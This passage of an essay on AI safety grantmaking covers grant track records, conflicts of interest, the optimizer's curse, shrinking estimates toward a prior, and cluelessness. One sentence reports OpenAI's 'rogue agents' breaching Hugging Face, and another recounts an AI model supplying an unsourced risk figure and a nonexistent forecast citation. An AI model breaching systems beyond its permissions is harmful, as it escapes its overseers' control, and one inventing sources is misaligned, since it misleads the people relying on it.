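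### Checking past grants

Few funders publish the results of their grants. Sempere's review of early Long-Term Future Fund grants is still one of the few outside attempts to assess them. For about a quarter of the grants, he found too little public information to judge the outcome. If failed projects leave less public information than successful ones, the true success rate is lower than the 65% he found among the rest. According to the bulletin, the fund has not posted a payout report in a long time.

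Some funders check one evaluator's opinion against another's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes quick "speculation grants" before its recommenders finish. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety had already received about $434,000 this way when the full process recommended $289,000. Lightcone Commons lets donors give trusted people a budget for quick grants, and refunds that budget if the next round's evaluators want to fund the same project. Both systems reward people for predicting what other evaluators will like, which is useful only if those evaluators are right.

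The most disputed grant in the field's history is the $30 million over three years that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) awarded to OpenAI in March 2017. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board, and Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

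Critics say Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI gave money and respectability to a company that later started an AI race. Defenders reply that OpenAI already had $1 billion in pledges. But OpenAI later said it had received only about $135 million in donations, so the grant was more than a fifth of the total. Holden Karnofsky's board seat gave Open Philanthropy some influence, and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left. In November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days.

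Very small effects would decide whether Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI was a mistake. At Stein-Perlman's current rate, giving that money elsewhere averts 45 microdooms, each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. Bringing powerful AI forward by two days adds 54, at 27 per day. Money probably did more good in 2017, when the field was tiny. If it averted ten times as much risk then, a speed-up of about 17 days would add as much risk as the money could have averted elsewhere. But if having an ally on OpenAI's board lowered the risk by 0.05 percentage points, that averted 500 microdooms. Nobody can measure any of these effects, so people have argued about the grant for nine years. The board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, which was reversed within days, is evidence that a board seat gives less control than it appears to on paper.

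### Private information, friends and shared opinions

Much of what grantmakers know is confidential. For example, a former colleague may say only in private that a director is hard to work with. Confidentiality makes references franker, which is valuable because applicants have a reason to exaggerate, but it also means that false rumours can go unanswered. Lightcone Commons describes evaluation as often adversarial and says there are few reliable signs of a good grant, and even fewer that applicants can't game. Its donors can read almost all the evaluations before they commit money, but the public can't.

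The people who know an organisation best often have ties to it. Habryka, a former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, runs Lightcone Commons and evaluates its grants. He also heads Lightcone Infrastructure, which received $1.3 million in the 2025 S-process. When the Long-Term Future Fund decided to spend part of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, Lightcone waived its fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict. A commenter on the closing announcement replied that bias in where the money goes is the bigger problem, since many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. Barring evaluators from funding their own employers does not address this bias.

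Donors' wealth can create another conflict of interest. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, who founded the funding platform Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have large financial stakes in AI. Stan reports that Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving supports, investigated the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's rogue agents. A funder can sincerely support such work and still lose money if it succeeds.

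Overlapping staff and shared rumours also make agreement less informative. If n evaluators' errors are equally correlated, their average is as accurate as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent evaluators, where r is the correlation. Eight evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.8 independent ones. A donor who sees eight funders support an organisation should therefore ask how many of them looked into it themselves.

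### Why is there no GiveWell for AI safety?

AI safety evaluators mostly base their recommendations on their judgment of particular people. They have no trials like those GiveWell can rely on for malaria nets, which work much the same whoever hands them out. A recommendation goes out of date quickly because these people's plans may change within months, and explaining it publicly can embarrass someone.

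There has been little demand for public research on AI safety organisations. In 2025, 2,171 people gave $1.5 million to Longview Philanthropy's pooled fund, which is for donors who don't want to investigate organisations themselves. Coefficient Giving gave more than 250 times as much to AI safety that year, and it has its own investigators. Public reviews have come from individuals such as Hoskin, Mowshowitz and Dickens, who have other work and can stop at any time.

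Anthropic's employees could change this, because thousands of them may soon be choosing charities independently. But Lightcone Commons already offers private evaluations to people who give $100,000 or more a year, and donors who can get private advice have less reason to pay for public reviews.

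## How far can these estimates be trusted?

Sempere's simulation of technical safety research gives a median cost of $26.7 million for averting a basis point of risk and a mean cost of about $94 billion. Both figures are correct, even though the mean is 3,500 times the median.

### One simulation, three prices

Sempere divides the AI safety community's cost by the amount of risk he guesses it has removed, which is 1 to 200 basis points. The distribution he fits to that range also allows smaller values, so a few simulations divide by a number close to zero and give an enormous cost per basis point.

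Suppose that $27 million averts one basis point of risk in 99 cases out of 100, and only three-millionths of a basis point in the last case. The cost in that last case is $9 trillion per basis point, which raises the mean cost to $90 billion per basis point. But a donor's expected impact barely changes, because $27 million still averts 0.99 basis points on average.

The average that matters to a donor is the risk averted per dollar, which Sempere puts at 0.136 basis points per $1 million, or about $7.4 million per basis point. This cost is lower than the median because the cases in which the field achieved a lot raise the average risk averted per dollar. The same simulation can support a price of $7.4 million, $26.7 million or $94 billion, so his range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion is more informative to a donor than any of the three.

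If the model also allowed for harm, the number Sempere divides by could be zero or negative, which would make an average price per basis point meaningless.

### An error that lasted 40 days

Hazem published the calculator for safety careers on 8 April 2026 with a 0.75% probability of catastrophe. That figure stood until 18 May, when a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety said that the group's real figure was 25% and that even its lowest individual forecast was above 0.75%. Hazem had used an AI model to find sources and could not say where the 0.75% came from. The post also cited a January 2026 Samotsvety forecast of when AGI would arrive, but that forecast does not exist, and the real one dates from January 2023.

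Several people had discussed the post by then, and Dickens had praised much of its setup. The wrong figure looked reasonable because it fell between two others in the post, 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from experts on existential risk. The result didn't look wrong either. Anyone who had bought a malaria net would notice a price overstated 33-fold, but nobody has the experience to tell whether a safety career averts 0.013 microdooms or 0.43.

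### The optimizer's curse

Even estimates without blunders mislead a donor who picks the highest one. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The optimizer's curse*. If each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the top-ranked option is probably a good one, but its estimate is probably too high. The EA Forum's reference page *Optimizer's curse* quotes their smallest example, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so a donor who picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

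Because of the optimiser's curse, evaluators tend to choose the options they understand least. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated an evaluator comparing 30 charity programmes whose true effects all came from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per $1 million. The evaluator's errors had a standard deviation of 50 lives for half of the programmes and 200 for the other half. The evaluator chose one of the poorly understood programmes 93% of the time, and usually a better-understood one would have saved more lives. Ignoring the poorly understood half saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing from all 30.

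A donor comparing AI safety with malaria nets is in a similar position, because estimates for safety work contain much larger errors. However, titotal assumed that both groups of programmes varied equally in their true effects. If safety projects differ more from one another in their true effects than health charities do, a high estimate for a safety project is more believable than in the simulation.

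Donors can't avoid the optimizer's curse by refusing to calculate. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), a donor who informally compares how good several groups seem is still choosing the best-looking option from a set of unreliable judgements. titotal expects gut feeling to make the problem worse, because it adds another source of error.

### Shrinking an estimate toward a prior

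Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what someone would have expected before seeing the estimate. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, applied this to donations in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He argued against giving to whatever has the highest calculated value, however rough the calculation.

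One of his examples is the website BeerAdvocate, which ranks each beer as if it already had ten reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with a single five-star review gets 3.78, and one with a hundred gets 4.88. For charities there are no reviews to count, so the weight depends on two spreads (standard deviations). The prior spread is how much projects really differ, and the estimate spread is how large the errors are:

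weight on the estimate = prior spread² ÷ (prior spread² + estimate spread²)

The rest of the weight goes to the prior. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky.

Cost-effectiveness varies by large factors, so it is easier to use base-10 logarithms, in which 1,000 becomes 3. Suppose a donor expects a typical project to be about as good as some benchmark, such as malaria nets, with a prior spread of 0.5. About two-thirds of projects then fall within a factor of 3 of the benchmark. A calculation puts a safety project at 1,000 times the benchmark, with an estimate spread of 1.5, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of 30. The weight on the estimate is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 2.25) = 0.1. The adjusted logarithm is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and 10^0.3 is about 2. The project is probably about twice as good as the benchmark. (Two is the median. The mean is about 3.6, because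 the adjusted distribution still has a long upper tail.)

The weakness of this method is that the prior largely decides the answer. The table changes only the prior spread.

| Prior spread | Weight on the estimate | 1,000 times the benchmark shrinks to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3% | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 10% | 2 times |
| 1 | 31% | 8 times |
| 1.5 | 50% | 32 times |
| 2 | 64% | 83 times |

The answer also depends on where the prior is centred. If the donor expects a typical safety project to be ten times as good as the benchmark, the answer in the second row rises from 2 to 16.

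David Barry made a similar point in the comments on Karnofsky's post. He took a published estimate of $100 per life saved, assumed that it described the best 5% of charities, and worked out what a typical charity would cost. The result was $4,500 per life if the middle 95% of charities differ by a factor of 10,000, and $260 if they differ by a factor of ten. The philosopher Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust for a prior, but he thought Karnofsky's bell-shaped prior was wrong for extreme cases. Under that prior, if a claim is rough enough, it counts for less the more extravagant it is.

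Karnofsky conceded that people can reasonably disagree about which projects to base a prior on, and that he couldn't usefully state his own. He preferred to rely on intuition and say so openly. Most funders do roughly the same, but this gives outsiders little to check.

For AI safety, the choice of prior matters most in comparisons with other causes. At Stein-Perlman's $67 million per basis point, safety work saves lives about 60 times as cheaply as malaria nets. That advantage shrinks to 1.5 times if the estimate gets a weight of 10%, and to almost 8 times if it gets 50%. Shrinkage also brings the figures for different safety projects closer together, but it leaves their order unchanged if the estimates are equally rough and share the same prior.

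Additional estimates help more when their errors are independent. Four independent estimates of 1,000 times the benchmark, each with a spread of 1.5, would raise the second row's answer from 2 to about 8. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the answer would rise only to about 3. Published figures for AI safety are probably closer to the correlated case.

### When the work might do harm

Shrinking an estimate toward zero can't turn a good project into a bad one, but safety work can increase the risk. The simplest way to include this is to add a term for harm:

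expected reduction = chance of any effect × (g × benefit − (1 − g) × harm)

Here g is the chance that an effect, if there is one, is good. For a small safety project, Rethink Priorities assumes by default a 96.4% chance of no effect, a g of 70%, and a harm 30% as large as the benefit. If a success averts 100 microdooms, the expected reduction is 3.6% × (70% × 100 − 30% × 30), or about 2.2 microdooms. The table shows how this result changes with g and the size of the harm.

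| Size of harm, compared with the benefit | g = 70% | g = 60% | g = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Equal | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Double | 0.4 | −0.7 | −1.8 |

Lowering g from 70% to 60% reduces the value by about a fifth in the first row and by half in the second, and makes the project harmful in expectation in the third. No evaluator can reliably tell a 70% chance from a 60% one for this kind of work, so the result depends mostly on whether the possible harm is small compared with the benefit.

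Yudkowsky's comment on Hazem's post implies that even the first row is too generous. He thinks nonsensical work does harm by taking up attention. If each of the 96.4% of projects that supposedly have no effect added just 2.3 microdooms, the whole expected gain would disappear. Dickens raised a related worry that research on aligning today's models may crowd out work on aligning superintelligent ones.

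Hazem suggested giving safety work a 90% chance of lowering the risk by 10% per doubling and a 10% chance of raising it by the same amount, which averages to an 8% reduction. Dickens was unsure about this, and thought it mattered more that people entering the field could first explain why past safety work did harm and how they would avoid repeating it. His advice is sensible, because a newcomer who knows how a project might backfire can sometimes choose a different one, whereas a better estimate of g doesn't change the project.

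Risk aversion gives possible harm more weight. A donor who considers adding a microdoom twice as bad as averting one is good should count the harm double. If harm and benefit are equal in size, the third row then applies instead of the second, and the project is barely worth funding at 70% and not worth funding at 60%. Another donor may instead want the world to avoid the worst outcomes, whoever causes them. That donor cares about the net change in the chance of catastrophe and should fund any project with a positive figure if nothing better is available.

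Spreading money across many projects protects a donor against bad luck in any one of them, but much less against the whole field doing harm in the same way, for instance by making AI easier to sell.

### Effects that may have no precise probability

All these adjustments assume that a donor can put a number on g. The philosopher Hilary Greaves questions that kind of assumption in *Cluelessness*, which distinguishes two ways of being ignorant of an action's distant effects. An example of the first is helping an old lady across a road, which delays other people, changes which children they conceive, and might lead to a dictator in the next century. But not helping her is just as likely to lead to one, so the two possibilities cancel out in expectation.

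In the harder cases, there are serious reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves gives the example of malaria nets. Saving children changes the size of the population, which could affect other people far more than the nets help the children, and there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. Safety research is also a hard case, because a method that makes AI more reliable may prevent a catastrophe but may also speed up AI development.

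Greaves explores the idea that people in this position should hold imprecise credences, meaning a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a donor can say only that g is between 40% and 70%, and that harm and benefit are equal in size. The expected reduction runs from −0.7 to +1.4 microdooms. Under one rule Greaves considers, the donor may either fund the project or not, because neither choice is better across the whole range, but under a stricter rule neither choice is permissible.

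In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) takes this much further. He argues that nobody has yet thought of many important consequences, and that people trying to do good have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions. In his model of an AI safety project, some reasonable inputs make the project good and others make it bad, and he sees no principled way to choose among them. He concludes that nobody can justify preferring one action to another on the basis of their total consequences for everyone, over all time. Other reasons for acting, such as honesty or compassion, would remain.

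There are several replies:

- Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats such probabilities as fragile, meaning that new information could easily change them, but still usable. He also argues that people make better decisions with precise numbers, and that forecasters' success with hard political questions suggests that their guesses beat chance. DiGiovanni considers this weak evidence about effects that are much larger and stranger.
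- Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that a range is as arbitrary as a single number. In the example above, a range of 51% to 70% would make the project good throughout, and the donor may have no better reason for choosing 40% than 51% as the lower end.
- Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, objects to the widest possible range, from 0 to 1, because someone who starts there can't learn from experience in some cases.
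- Another critic, Ngo, points out that people never foresee every consequence of everyday decisions either, and still make them sensibly. DiGiovanni answers that everyday choices seldom depend on how someone fills in the unknown details.

The dispute is still open. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that an essay competition on the dispute attracted 76 entries in August 2026. The judges withheld the largest prize, worth up to $50,000, and according to the post, the essays had not significantly changed their minds. But DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so this is little evidence that the replies fail.

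Cluelessness is a much bigger problem for some uses of the estimates than for others. To claim that averting a microdoom is worth trillions of future lives, we have to know that the distant future would be good and that the project wouldn't make it worse in some other way. A donor who cares mainly about people alive today needs to know only whether the project makes those people less likely to die in an AI catastrophe. That is still uncertain, but it involves only a few decades and mechanisms that researchers can study.

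### What rough estimates are good for

In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Jonah argued that charities may differ in value by several orders of magnitude, and that people often miss differences of that size when they rely on intuition alone. Amodei replied that once people write down probabilities, the caveats "seem to disappear" and the numbers look decisive. But intuitions can also become outdated. In the same reply, Amodei named asteroid impacts and nuclear war as the main existential risks he took seriously at the time, whereas fifteen years later he was asking AI companies to slow down.

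Written estimates at least let other people find mistakes. The Samotsvety member could correct Hazem's 0.75% because Hazem had published the number and named its source, instead of writing only that safety careers are very valuable. A shared model can also expose inconsistent beliefs. Hazem proposed a single calculator for AI and pandemics, so that nobody could assume a high risk from pandemics when evaluating AI work and a low one when evaluating pandemic work.

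Rankings of similar projects are fairly reliable. The largest unknowns mostly cancel out when evaluators compare two research fellowships or two safety jobs. The fellowships may still differ in cost, in how many fellows would have entered the field anyway, and in how good the fellows are, but evaluators can investigate all of these. Comparing lobbying with research is much harder, because less of the uncertainty cancels out and the possible harms differ. Hazem would act on a comparison between causes only if one came out at least five times better, and a similar margin seems sensible between different kinds of safety projects.

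Estimates can rule out very poor projects. If a project is estimated to cost $100 billion per basis point, then even if the true figure were 100 times lower, it would cost $1 billion per basis point, nearly 40 times Sempere's median for technical research. Estimates are far less useful for confirming that a project is excellent, because the optimizer's curse is strongest at the top of a ranking.

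Comparisons with global health are less reliable. Applying the prior can reduce a 60-fold advantage for safety work to almost nothing, and the evidence for malaria nets is far stronger. The comparisons can still show a sceptic which beliefs would make safety work the better choice, and Hazem now describes the original post in this way.

Estimates may be most useful for deciding what to find out next. Suppose a $1 million project has a 60% chance of averting 3 microdooms and a 40% chance of adding 3, for an average reduction of 0.6. The donor should choose ordinary extra funding instead, which averts 1.5 microdooms for the same money at Stein-Perlman's rate. But if a study could reveal beforehand whether the project would help or harm, the donor would fund the project only in the good case and could expect to avert 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4 microdooms. That is 0.9 more than without the study,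 so the study would be worth up to $600,000 at the same rate. A better estimate of P(doom) would not help this donor if it scaled both options equally, because the choice would stay the same.
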